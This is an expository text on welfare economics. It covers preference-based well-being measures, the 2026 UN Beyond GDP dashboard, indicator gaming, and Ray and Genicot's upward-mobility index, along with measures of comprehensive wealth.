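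The remaining option is to use people's preferences. Researchers can ask people what they would give up for better health, observe what they pay for it, or estimate how strongly health and income affect reported life satisfaction. If doubling a person's income raises satisfaction by 0.3 points and a serious illness lowers it by 0.6, the illness is as bad as losing three-quarters of one's income. Using reported satisfaction would undervalue health if ill people had lowered their expectations, which is Sen's objection to relying on contentment.

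### Preferences against dominance

Using preferences leads to a deeper problem when people want different things. Two principles seem hard to reject:

- *Respect for preferences*: if everyone affected is indifferent between two situations, neither is better than the other.
- *Dominance*: someone who has more of every good than another person is better off, so a transfer of goods that narrows the gap between them is an improvement.

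In 2003 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy showed that these principles conflict. Suppose Ann and Bob care only about weekly income and daily free time. Ann considers an extra $100 a week worth three free hours a day, while Bob considers one free hour a day worth $300 a week.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | $300, 8 hours | $100, 6 hours |
| Situation 2 | $200, 7 hours | $200, 7 hours |
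| Situation 3 | $400, 1 hour | $800, 5 hours |
| Situation 4 | $500, 2 hours | $700, 4 hours |

In the first situation, Ann has more of both goods. If she gives Bob $100 and does an hour of his housework, they reach the second situation, which is an improvement according to dominance. Ann and Bob are both indifferent between the second and third situations, because Ann gains $200 and loses six hours of free time, while Bob gains $600 and loses two hours. In the third situation, Bob has more of both goods, so if he gives Ann $100 and an hour of free time, they reach the fourth situation, which is another improvement.

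But both are indifferent between the fourth situation and the first. Ann has gained $200 and lost six hours, and Bob has gained $600 and lost two. Two improvements have therefore left them in a situation no better than the first. To avoid the contradiction, we must sometimes either override people's preferences or deny that a person with more of everything is better off.

Any index with the same weights for everyone satisfies dominance but overrides some people's preferences. Rawls's theory faces the same choice. His difference principle concerns the least advantaged, whom he identified by their share of *primary goods*, which include liberties, opportunities, income, wealth, the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that with more than one such good, someone has to weigh them against each other, which is about as hard as comparing people's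 well-being.

Rawls thought the problem was smaller than it looked, because his theory first gives everyone the same basic liberties and fair opportunities, so only the remaining goods need weights, and because he expected people with little income to have little power as well. To set the weights, he would ask which combination of goods a representative member of the least advantaged group would rationally prefer. This works if the same people have the least of every good. But if one group has less money and another less power, we need the weights to identify the least advantaged group before we can ask what its members would prefer. Rawls did not want to use each person's own preferences, because he held people responsible for adjusting their aims to a fair share of resources.

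### Converting health into income

Fleurbaey and others have proposed the opposite solution, which respects preferences and gives up some dominance. They ask what income, combined with full health, each person would find as good as their present income and health. This is also called an equivalent income, but we call it *health-adjusted income* to distinguish it from Atkinson's equivalent income, which summarises a whole distribution rather than describing one person's life.

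| | Income | Health | Would give up for full health | Health-adjusted income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | Moderate pain | 50% of income | 20 |
| Bob | 30 | Severe pain | 10% of income | 27 |

Ann has a higher income and better health than Bob, but counts as worse off because pain matters much more to her than to him. Statisticians can then apply a measure such as Atkinson's to everyone's health-adjusted income without choosing a weight for health themselves.

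Critics find it perverse to count Bob as better off when he is poorer and sicker. He may have got used to severe pain because he never had any prospect of relief. A defender can reply that the alternative is to tell Ann that her pain matters less than she thinks. This reply is persuasive if the two want different things from life, but not if Bob has low expectations because he has been badly treated.

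The choice of full health as the reference point also affects the ranking. Suppose we asked instead what income, combined with severe pain, would be as good for each person as their present life. Bob's figure would stay at 30. Ann might need 70 to compensate for the extra pain, so she would count as much better off than Bob. Full health is the more natural reference, because many people would agree that income is a fair basis for comparing two healthy people. The right reference for free time, climate or family life is much less clear.

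### The UN report of May 2026

In 2024 the UN's member states asked for a limited set of indicators that every country could use alongside gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which countries already report on.

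| Part of the dashboard | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Foundational principles (5) | Deaths in conflict; experience of discrimination or harassment; violence against women by partners; greenhouse gas emissions; biodiversity |
| Current well-being (14) | Household disposable income; underused labour; unpaid domestic and care work; healthy life expectancy; low-birthweight babies; minimum proficiency in reading and maths; digital skills; homicides; feeling safe after dark; life satisfaction; loneliness; satisfaction with public services; air pollution in cities; safe drinking water |
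| Equity and inclusion (6) | Wealth share of the richest 1%; Gini coefficient of income; share of people below a societal poverty line; women's hourly earnings relative to men's; share of rural people within 2 km of an all-season road; multidimensional poverty index |
| Sustainability and resilience (6) | Produced capital; young people not in education, work or training; years of life lost to early death; trust in other people; confidence in the civil service; environmental assets |

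None of the 31 indicators directly measures mobility between generations, so the dashboard would not distinguish the two histories of the five families. The group probably left mobility out because it preferred indicators that countries already produce, and few countries can link adults' incomes to their parents'. The dashboard also has no indicator for the gap in education between richer and poorer families. It reports how many children reach a minimum standard in reading and maths, which is more useful to someone who wants schooling to be adequate than to someone who wants it to be equal. The group does ask countries to break their figures down by income, which would reveal the gap.

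Even the chosen equity indicators have weak data. On average, countries produce a Gini coefficient only once every three years. Only about 30% of countries base their figure for the wealth of the richest 1% directly on surveys and wealth accounts, and researchers estimate much of the rest with models.

The group also wanted a headline number to publish alongside GDP, but its members "did not reach consensus" on one. The report describes two options as illustrations.

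One would adjust average household income for inequality, raising it for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it for less equal ones. The group does not choose an inequality measure. If we use the Gini coefficient and take 0.40 as the reference, a simple version multiplies income by (1 − Gini)/0.60. Early's income stays at 40, while Late's falls from 50 to 46. If we instead use the richest fifth's share of income, with 50% as the reference, Late's adjusted income is 43. Growth between the two dates falls from 25% to 14% with the Gini coefficient, or to 8% with the richest fifth's share.

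The other option starts from the same adjusted income and reduces it further when a country falls short in health, environmental quality or other dimensions. Suppose life expectancy in Late is three years below the benchmark and people would give up 3% of their income for each missing year. Late's adjusted income would then fall from 46 to about 42. This resembles health-adjusted income but applies to a whole country, and the weights would again come from people's preferences. The group says that researchers have estimated such weights for life expectancy but not yet for some other dimensions. As the report describes it, the index is reduced when a country is below the benchmark but not raised when it is above, so further health gains in a country where people already live longer than the benchmark would not change it.

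Governments have discussed the proposals but have not yet agreed on them. According to the United Nations (2026), more than 160 governments and organisations sent comments over the summer, and a paper summarising the main points went to member states in September. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and some wanted a single index. Mexico has matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own statistics. Talks resumed in November, led by Spain and Malaysia, to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

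### One number or many

A dashboard shows where a country is doing badly and lets readers apply their own weights. It can also combine data about different groups from different sources, such as homicides from police records and loneliness from surveys. However, it rarely shows whether a country has made progress overall. If every indicator improves, the country has made progress whatever the weights. But if each of 31 indicators independently had an 80% chance of improving, all of them would improve only about one time in a thousand.

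An index always gives an overall result, even when its indicators move in different directions. According to a United Nations transcript of the report's launch, the expert group's co-chair Nora Lustig argued that dashboards alone cannot tell us in such cases whether well-being is improving overall. The political argument for an index is that only another single number can compete with GDP. Bizikova and Adhikari reviewed reactions to the report and found that some commentators hold this view, while others think a single number would defeat the purpose of going beyond GDP.

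Governments still have to weigh indicators against each other when no weights are published. A government that funds a road instead of a clinic has made such a trade-off, and an index would at least expose it to criticism. However, no index can represent the view that some wrongs cannot be outweighed. Rawls gave basic liberties priority over income, but in an ordinary weighted average, enough income can make up for any loss of liberty. The expert group itself says that torture and forced disappearances cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics.

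A reasonable compromise is to publish the dashboard and state which weights would support which verdict. Suppose a country's poverty score improves by 2 points and its mobility score worsens by 1. Their weighted average improves if poverty has more than a third of the weight. Readers who disagree about the exact weights may still agree that poverty deserves more than a third. Britain uses a different compromise, a small dashboard drawn from a large one. The Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) draws on the office's 59 annual measures and seven quarterly headline measures.

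### When an indicator becomes a target

Governments can often improve an indicator without helping the people it describes. Redrawing postal boundaries to make postcodes look more equal is an extreme example. The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary statistics in the 1970s, now known as Goodhart's law.

In 1999 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised to end child poverty within twenty years, and his government set a target of halving it by 2010. Children counted as poor if their household had less than 60% of the median income. The government greatly increased tax credits and benefits for families with children, and the number of poor children fell from 3.4 million in 1998–99 to 2.3 million in 2010–11, which was still 600,000 more than the target allowed. Over the same period, poverty rose among working-age adults without children, whom the target did not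 cover.

Critics accused the government of pursuing "poverty plus a pound", which meant lifting families from just below the line to just above it. A headcount does create an incentive to do this, because it doesn't measure how far below the line people are. The accusation was probably exaggerated, since the tax credits also went to families far below the line.

The last part of the fall was misleading for another reason. Child poverty fell by 300,000 in 2010–11 largely because the median income fell, which lowered the poverty line. By then Parliament had set four targets for 2020, including one with a fixed poverty line that would not fall with the median. In 2016 it repealed all four. Ministers had to report on workless households and school results instead, though the government still had to publish the income figures.

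Using several indicators makes this kind of error easier to notice, but combining them into an index can create new ways to raise the score. The HDI formula values one more year of expected schooling in Benin at about $970 per person, almost three times as much as an extra year of life. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic returns. Expected schooling depends on how many children enrol, not on what they learn, so a government could raise its score by enrolling more children without hiring more teachers.

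## Judging an economy by the derivative of welfare

Most of the measures so far describe an economy at one date. We can also judge an economy by whether and how quickly it is improving, using the rate of change, or *derivative*, of social welfare. By that standard, a poor country that is improving fast can rank above a rich one that has stopped improving.

### Smith's progressive state

Adam Smith argued in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776) that labourers live best while a society is growing richer, not once it has become rich. England was much richer than the American colonies, but a common labourer earned the equivalent of 24 pence a day in New York and about 18 pence in London, and food was cheaper in America. China had long been one of the world's richest countries, yet travellers reported that its poor lived worse than any in Europe. Smith thought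 this was because its wealth had stopped growing. In Bengal, where he thought wealth was shrinking, hundreds of thousands of people starved in a single year.

His explanation was that employers usually have the advantage in bargaining because they can hold out longer in a dispute and tacitly agree not to raise wages. But when the demand for labour grows every year, they run short of workers and start to outbid one another. When demand stops growing, the population catches up with the number of jobs, and competition for work pushes wages down to what it takes to raise a family.

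On this account, growth is good for labourers mainly because it raises the level of their wages. The last step in the argument, that wages fall back to subsistence when growth slows, has not held up, because families in rich countries became smaller as wages rose. Smith also mentioned a benefit of improvement itself, the labourer's "comfortable hope of bettering his condition", which he thought made people work harder. However, his comparison of wages left out enslaved workers. About a fifth of the population of the thirteen colonies lived in slavery and did not benefit from high wages.

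### Weighting each person's gain

Whether welfare is rising depends partly on who gains. If W is a social welfare function of people's incomes, its rate of change over time is

dW/dt = Σ (∂W/∂yᵢ) × (dyᵢ/dt)

Here dyᵢ/dt is how fast person i's income is changing, and ∂W/∂yᵢ, which economists call a *social marginal welfare weight*, is how much W rises when that person gets one more dollar. The formula multiplies each person's gain by this moral weight and adds up the results.

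With Atkinson's measure, the weights are proportional to y^(−ε). Suppose incomes in the five-household economy moved from Early to Late in thirty equal yearly steps. The table shows the first year, with the poorest household's weight set to 1.

| Income in Early | Gain in the first year | Weighted gain, ε = 1 | Weighted gain, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $67 | $67 | $67 |
| $20,000 | $67 | $33 | $17 |
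| $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $40,000 | $133 | $33 | $8 |
| $100,000 | $1,400 | $140 | $14 |
| Total | $1,667 | $273 | $106 |

The richest household receives 84% of the extra dollars, but its gain accounts for only 51% of the rise in welfare at ε = 1 and 13% at ε = 2.

The sign of the derivative is more reliable than its size. Suppose one country has an equivalent income of 3 that grows by 5% a year, and another has an equivalent income of 60 that grows by 1%. The first gains 0.15 a year and the second 0.6. If W is equivalent income, the second country is improving faster, but if W is the logarithm of equivalent income, the first is. Both versions of W rank every pair of distributions in the same order, and welfare is rising in both countries under either version. Ranking countries by how fast they are improving therefore depends on a choice of scale that the ranking of distributions does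 not settle.

### Choosing the weights directly

If we replace time, t, with a tax rate, the same formula gives the effect on welfare of a small change in the tax. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) proposes that governments should choose the weights for such calculations directly, without deriving them from a welfare function.

To judge a small reform that leaves tax revenue unchanged, a government would estimate how much money each person gains or loses, multiply each amount by that person's weight, add up the results, and approve the reform if the total is positive. People may respond by working more or less, but a small change in hours hardly affects their well-being, because they had already chosen the hours that suited them best. The change in hours does affect how much tax they pay, so the government has to include it when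 checking that revenue stays the same.

This method allows weights to depend on things that a function of well-being leaves out:

- To reflect the libertarian view that people are entitled to their earnings, the weight can rise with the tax a person already pays.
- To relieve poverty, everyone below the poverty line can have a weight of 1 and everyone above it a weight of 0.
- To favour people who cannot work over people who would work if benefits were lower, the second group can have a weight of 0.
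- To promote equality of opportunity, only people from disadvantaged backgrounds can have a positive weight.

Saez and Stantcheva calculated what weights for equality of opportunity would mean for the top American tax rate. People whose parents had below-median incomes make up half the population but only 17% of the top 1% of earners, so the average weight in the top 1% is about a third of the average for everyone. Their formula for the best top tax rate is (1 − G)/(1 − G + 0.75), where G is that ratio. It gives 47% with these weights, compared with 57% for a utilitarian who gives almost no weight to another dollar for the very rich.

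Saez and Stantcheva acknowledge that their method judges only small changes and cannot rank two tax systems that are far apart. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, proved that the difficulty goes deeper. Small steps add up to large ones, and with most weights of this kind the steps can go round in a circle. Here is a simplified example, in which a dollar counts for more when it goes to whoever consumes less:

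1. Ann works short hours and consumes 15, while Bob consumes 20. Moving 1 from Bob to Ann is an improvement, and leaves them with 16 and 19.
2. A tax reform leads Ann to work longer and consume 31. The extra 15 exactly makes up for her extra effort, so nobody is better or worse off.
3. Bob now consumes less than Ann, so moving 1 from Ann to Bob is an improvement. They have 30 and 20.
4. Another reform returns Ann to short hours and a consumption of 15, and again nobody is better or worse off.

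After two improvements and two neutral changes, Ann and Bob are back where they started. This inconsistency arises because Ann's weight depends only on her consumption, while her well-being also depends on how hard she works. Sher shows that weights are consistent only if they could have come from a welfare function that transforms each person's well-being and adds up the results. The libertarian weights fail this test, and so do poverty weights that depend on consumption.

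Saez and Stantcheva claimed only to judge small reforms, and a government could use their weights to assess a single reform. But if it relied on them every year, it might approve a series of reforms that returned the economy to where it started. So even if we choose weights directly, we still have to say which distributions are better than others.

### An axiom about growth rates

In 1974 Hollis Chenery and colleagues proposed judging a country's growth by a weighted sum of the growth rates of its income groups. Economists now often plot a *growth incidence curve*, which shows growth at each rank of the distribution. From Early to Late, incomes grew by 20% at the bottom, then by 10%, 0%, 10% and 42% at successively higher ranks. Whether this growth favoured the poor depends on the definition. Some economists call growth *pro-poor* whenever poor people's incomes rise, which they did here.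 Others require them to rise faster than average income, which grew by 25%.

Ray and Genicot (2023), in *Measuring Upward Mobility*, tried to derive the right weights from basic axioms. The main one, *growth progressivity*, is that moving percentage points of growth from a richer person to a poorer one increases upward mobility. Suppose two people have incomes of $5,000 and $10,000, both growing at 8% a year. By this axiom, upward mobility would be higher if the poorer person's income grew at 10% and the richer person's at 6%.

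The axiom is more demanding than it looks, because in this example the richer person loses $200 of growth and the poorer one gains only $100. Under Atkinson's formula, that trade is neutral at ε = 1 and an improvement only at higher values. Someone who accepts the lowest published estimates of inequality aversion, around 0.6, should therefore reject the axiom. Ray and Genicot also consider a weaker axiom, based on transfers of dollars of growth instead of percentage points, which allows any positive ε, but they strongly prefer the original.

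Over thirty years, a person who starts out poorer than someone else may overtake them, and it would be odd to keep favouring the first person afterwards. Ray and Genicot avoid this problem by applying the axiom at a single instant, when nobody can overtake anyone. They then extend the approach to longer periods in three theorems.

The first theorem shows that, given two mild technical conditions, a measure satisfies growth progressivity only if it is a weighted sum of people's growth rates, with larger weights for poorer people. In such a sum, each extra point of a given person's growth adds the same amount to the measure. Suppose instead that raising someone's growth from 2% to 3% added more than raising it from 1% to 2%. Take two people with almost the same income, both growing at 2%. Moving a point of growth from the slightly poorer one to the slightly richer one would then raise the measure,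 which contradicts the axiom. If it added less, moving a point to the slightly poorer person would lower the measure, which also contradicts the axiom.

The second theorem determines the weights. It adds three requirements:

- multiplying everyone's income by the same number, with growth rates unchanged, makes no difference;
- if everyone's growth rate rises, so does upward mobility;
- how we trade one person's growth against another's does not depend on anyone else.

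If the population has at least three people, the weights must then be proportional to y^(−α) for some α above zero. At α = 0.5, someone with $40,000 has twice the weight of someone with $160,000. At α = 1, the poorest household in Early has 46% of the total weight and the richest has under 5%.

The third theorem extends the measure to longer periods. It assumes that upward mobility over a period depends only on upward mobility at each instant, and that the figure for the whole period is the average of the figures for its parts, weighted by their length. The result, for a period of T years, is

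upward mobility = (1/T) × ln [Σ y_end^(−α) / Σ y_start^(−α)]^(−1/α)

This is the annual growth rate of Atkinson's equivalent income, a well-known welfare function, with α equal to ε − 1. Ray and Genicot derived it from axioms about growth, without assuming any welfare function.

| Early to Late | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Average income | 0.74% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 1 | 0.48% |
| Equivalent income, ε = 1.5 (α = 0.5) | 0.43% |
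| Equivalent income, ε = 2 (α = 1) | 0.43% |
| Income of the poorest household | 0.61% |

The row for ε = 1 lies just outside the family of measures that satisfy growth progressivity, because α would be zero. As α rises without limit, the index approaches the growth rate of the poorest household, which was higher than the rates of the three households above it.

### Why swapping families makes no difference

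The index uses only the lists of incomes at the start and end, so upward mobility is the same in both family histories of the five-household economy, whether every family keeps its rank or the top and bottom families swap places. Ray and Genicot see this as an advantage because few countries have records that link parents' incomes to their children's, but many have surveys of incomes at two dates.

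They also defend it on principle. Suppose Bob starts out poorer than Ann and overtakes her. His growth should get more weight than hers until their incomes meet, and less afterwards. When their incomes are equal, it makes no difference to the index which of them then becomes richer.

A more familiar measure, the share of children who earn more than their parents, does depend on who moves where. Ray criticizes it with an example in *Lectures on Economic Inequality*. Two people have incomes of $10,000 and $20,000, each growing at 1%. If 2 percentage points of growth shift from the richer person to the poorer, the rates become 3% and −1%. The gap between them is then closing, but the share of people whose incomes are rising falls from 100% to 50%.

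This is a fair criticism of counting winners, but "upward mobility" is a misleading name for what the index measures. The index would be high in a society where rulers' children always rule and servants' children always serve, as long as servants' incomes grew quickly. People who worry about a closed elite need a different statistic. Ray and Genicot partly address this with an extended index for cases where ethnicity, caste or religion matters as well as income. It also gives more weight to people whose group has a low average income, and it requires data on how each group's income has changed, but still not on individual families.

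They also warn that upward mobility is not the same as overall welfare, which depends on things like average income, inequality and poverty. For example, if every income grows at 2% a year, the index is 2%, however unequal the country was to begin with.

### Upward mobility in practice

Ray and Genicot tested the index with α set at 0.5. For Americans born between 1940 and 1984, it fell along with the share of children who out-earned their parents, and the decline looked similar for values of α from 0.1 to 5. The two measures agree partly because growth slowed, which lowers both. Growth also became less equal, with hardly any in the bottom two fifths of the distribution.

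The index and average growth diverged more sharply in their comparison of Brazil, India and France, which covered ten-year periods starting from 1980 onwards:

- In Brazil, both were close to zero in the 1980s. When growth returned, it went mostly to the richest fifth, and upward mobility was negative for periods that began between 1993 and 2003.
- In India, annual growth per person sped up from 2.75% to 5%, but upward mobility fell further and further behind it after 1990.
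- In France, growth was only about 1.5% a year until the late 1990s, but poorer people's incomes grew faster than average, and upward mobility reached about 2%.

Anyone who looked only at average growth would have put India far ahead of France.

The researchers also re-examined the Great Gatsby curve. Among the 13 rich countries in the original comparison, upward mobility was about 0.7 points a year lower where the Gini coefficient was ten points higher, in line with the curve. But across 71 countries between 1985 and 2015, there was no such pattern, and if anything, incomes at the bottom grew faster where inequality had been higher. This result is compatible with the original curve, which is about how much of an advantage richer parents pass on to their children. Ray points out that whether inequality strengthens that advantage is a separate question from whether it tilts growth towards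 the poor.

Genicot, Ray and Concha-Arriagada, in *Upward Mobility in Developing Countries*, applied the same index to 122 countries from 1990 to 2018.

| Average across countries, per year | Growth in average income | Upward mobility |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 1.68% | 1.72% |
| Latin America | 1.45% | 1.66% |
| Africa | 0.86% | 1.36% |
| Europe, Oceania, the US and Canada | 1.45% | 1.12% |

African countries grew more slowly than the richest group but had higher upward mobility, because poorer Africans' incomes grew faster than the average. But the differences within each region were larger than the differences between them. Like the welfare gap, the index is very sensitive to errors in the lowest recorded incomes. Ray and Genicot used averages for each tenth of the American population partly because the formula does not work for incomes of zero or less, which some of the poorest percentiles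 had.

### Whether future welfare is rising

Incomes can rise while a country uses up resources it will need later. A government that sells its forests and spends the money on salaries will raise both average and equivalent income until the trees are gone. Partha Dasgupta, Kirk Hamilton, Kenneth Arrow and other economists have therefore developed a derivative of welfare that takes the future into account.

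Let V be total welfare from now on, perhaps with a discount for later years. It depends on what a society has to work with, including buildings and machines, people's skills and health, and natural assets such as soil, forests and a stable climate. Its rate of change is

dV/dt = Σ pₖ × (dKₖ/dt)

Here Kₖ is the amount of asset k, and pₖ is its *shadow price*, which is how much V would rise if society had one more unit of it. The formula has the same form as the one for dW/dt, with assets in place of people. The sum is the change in *comprehensive wealth*, measured at constant prices, and if it is positive, V is rising. Suppose a country pumps oil worth 10 after costs, invests 6 of the proceeds in schools and roads, and consumes the other 4. Gross domestic product includes the whole 10, but comprehensive wealth falls by 4.

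The formula doesn't assume that the government manages the economy well, but it does depend on several other assumptions:

- The prices must reflect what each asset will add to future well-being, given how people will actually use it. Market prices are often a poor guide, since nobody pays for clean air.
- The changes must be small. If a fishery is close to collapse, the price of the remaining fish should rise steeply. With last year's price, a few new factories would seem to make up for losing the fishery.
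- The list of assets must be complete. Leaving out new technology or the quality of a country's institutions can change the sign of the result.
- When the population grows, someone has to decide whether total wealth or wealth per person matters. Most estimates use wealth per person.

Even with perfect data, a rising V doesn't guarantee that every future generation will live better than people do now. V is a total, so large gains over the next fifty years can outweigh a collapse after that. Most estimates also ignore who owns the assets, although a dollar of capital that supports a poor farmer may do more for welfare than a dollar in a rich person's second home.

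In the 1990s Hamilton and Michael Clemens found that many countries in sub-Saharan Africa were using up their resources faster than they were investing. A 2012 study by Arrow, Dasgupta and three co-authors covered the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela from 1995 to 2000. In every country except Venezuela, growth in human capital made up for the loss of natural resources. Their results depended heavily on health because they valued longer lives so highly compared with all other assets.

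Dasgupta's 2021 review for the British Treasury reported that, between 1992 and 2014, the world's produced capital per person doubled and its human capital per person grew by about 13%, while natural capital per person fell by almost 40%. The World Bank estimated in 2024 that total wealth per person rose by about 21% between 1995 and 2020, while renewable natural capital per person fell by more than 20%. The rise in total wealth is reassuring if machines and skills can replace most of what nature provides. If much of nature is irreplaceable, the Bank should have priced it higher, perhaps high enough to turn the gain into a loss.

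### Rising from a low level

Suppose everyone in one country has an income of 60, elections are free, and incomes have not grown for decades. In another country, the police torture critics, and equivalent income is 3 but rising by 5% a year. The second country ranks higher by growth rate, but it would take about sixty years to reach an equivalent income of 60, and until then almost anyone would live better in the first. Fast growth is also easier from a low starting point, because poor countries can adopt technologies already invented elsewhere.

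A defender of the derivative might prefer the second country's prospects because it will eventually overtake the first. That could be a good reason, but it concerns the total welfare of everyone over time, which is a level. It also assumes that 5% growth will last for more than sixty years, which is very rare.

A slave economy with improving conditions is a harder case. Suppose owners start to feed enslaved people better, so that the enslaved people's consumption rises by 3% a year. At ε = 2 these gains get enormous weight because the recipients are so poor, so measured welfare rises quickly. The economy remains gravely unjust because some people still own others. Rapid improvement is possible partly because the owners treated people so badly before. In 1964 Malcolm X compared this kind of progress to sticking a knife nine inches into someone's back and pulling it out six.

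Better food for enslaved people is still an improvement, and an abolitionist could welcome it without accepting slavery. But a derivative based on incomes can also have the wrong sign. After the American Civil War, output in the South fell sharply, partly because freed people chose to work fewer hours than their owners had forced them to work. A measure of output alone would count some of the gain from emancipation as a loss.

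Recovery after a crash can also make an economy look better than it is. Suppose every income halves overnight and then grows by 7% a year, taking ten years to return to its old level. Growth is excellent throughout, but by the end everyone has lost almost three years' worth of their old income. Ray and Genicot's index at least makes this easy to detect, because the figures for shorter periods average to the figure for the whole. Upward mobility over the decade is zero if we measure from just before the crash.

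Improvement might also be valuable in its own right. Smith's labourers enjoyed the hope of a better life, but if hope makes people happier now, it is already part of present welfare, and adding a bonus for growth would count it twice. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that a life that starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same moments in reverse order. His argument applies to individual lives and is hard to extend to a society over several generations. If incomes rise from 10 to 20 to 30 over a century, the people who lived on 10 will have died before incomes reach 30.

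### Direction and the effect of policy

It is often easier to establish whether welfare is rising or falling than to measure its level. If a survey misses a fifth of everyone's income at both dates, it will understate equivalent income but get its growth rate right. People with different theories may also disagree about how good the economy is but agree on whether a change improves it. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that we can tell that ending a famine makes a country more just without first describing a perfectly just society, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest.

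The philosopher John Simmons replied that small improvements can lead away from the best result, just as a climber who always goes uphill may end up on a minor peak. For example, giving poor families vouchers for private schools might help them at once but make it harder to build good public schools later. Sen's point holds for urgent wrongs such as famine, where nobody should wait for a complete theory. Simmons's reply matters more for reforms that are hard to undo.

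A derivative over time also doesn't show what caused the change. Equivalent income may rise because the price of a country's oil doubled, or fall because of a drought that the government handled well. To judge a policy, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If equivalent income fell by 1% in the drought but would have fallen by 4% without emergency food aid, the aid was a success even though welfare declined. Similarly, the oil producer's government did badly if equivalent income rose by 2% but could have risen by 5% with less corruption.

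Economists can't observe what would have happened under a different policy, so they estimate it, for instance by comparing districts that introduced a policy with similar ones that did not. These estimates are less certain than a growth rate, but they fit Rawls's difference principle better, because it compares sets of institutions rather than points in time.
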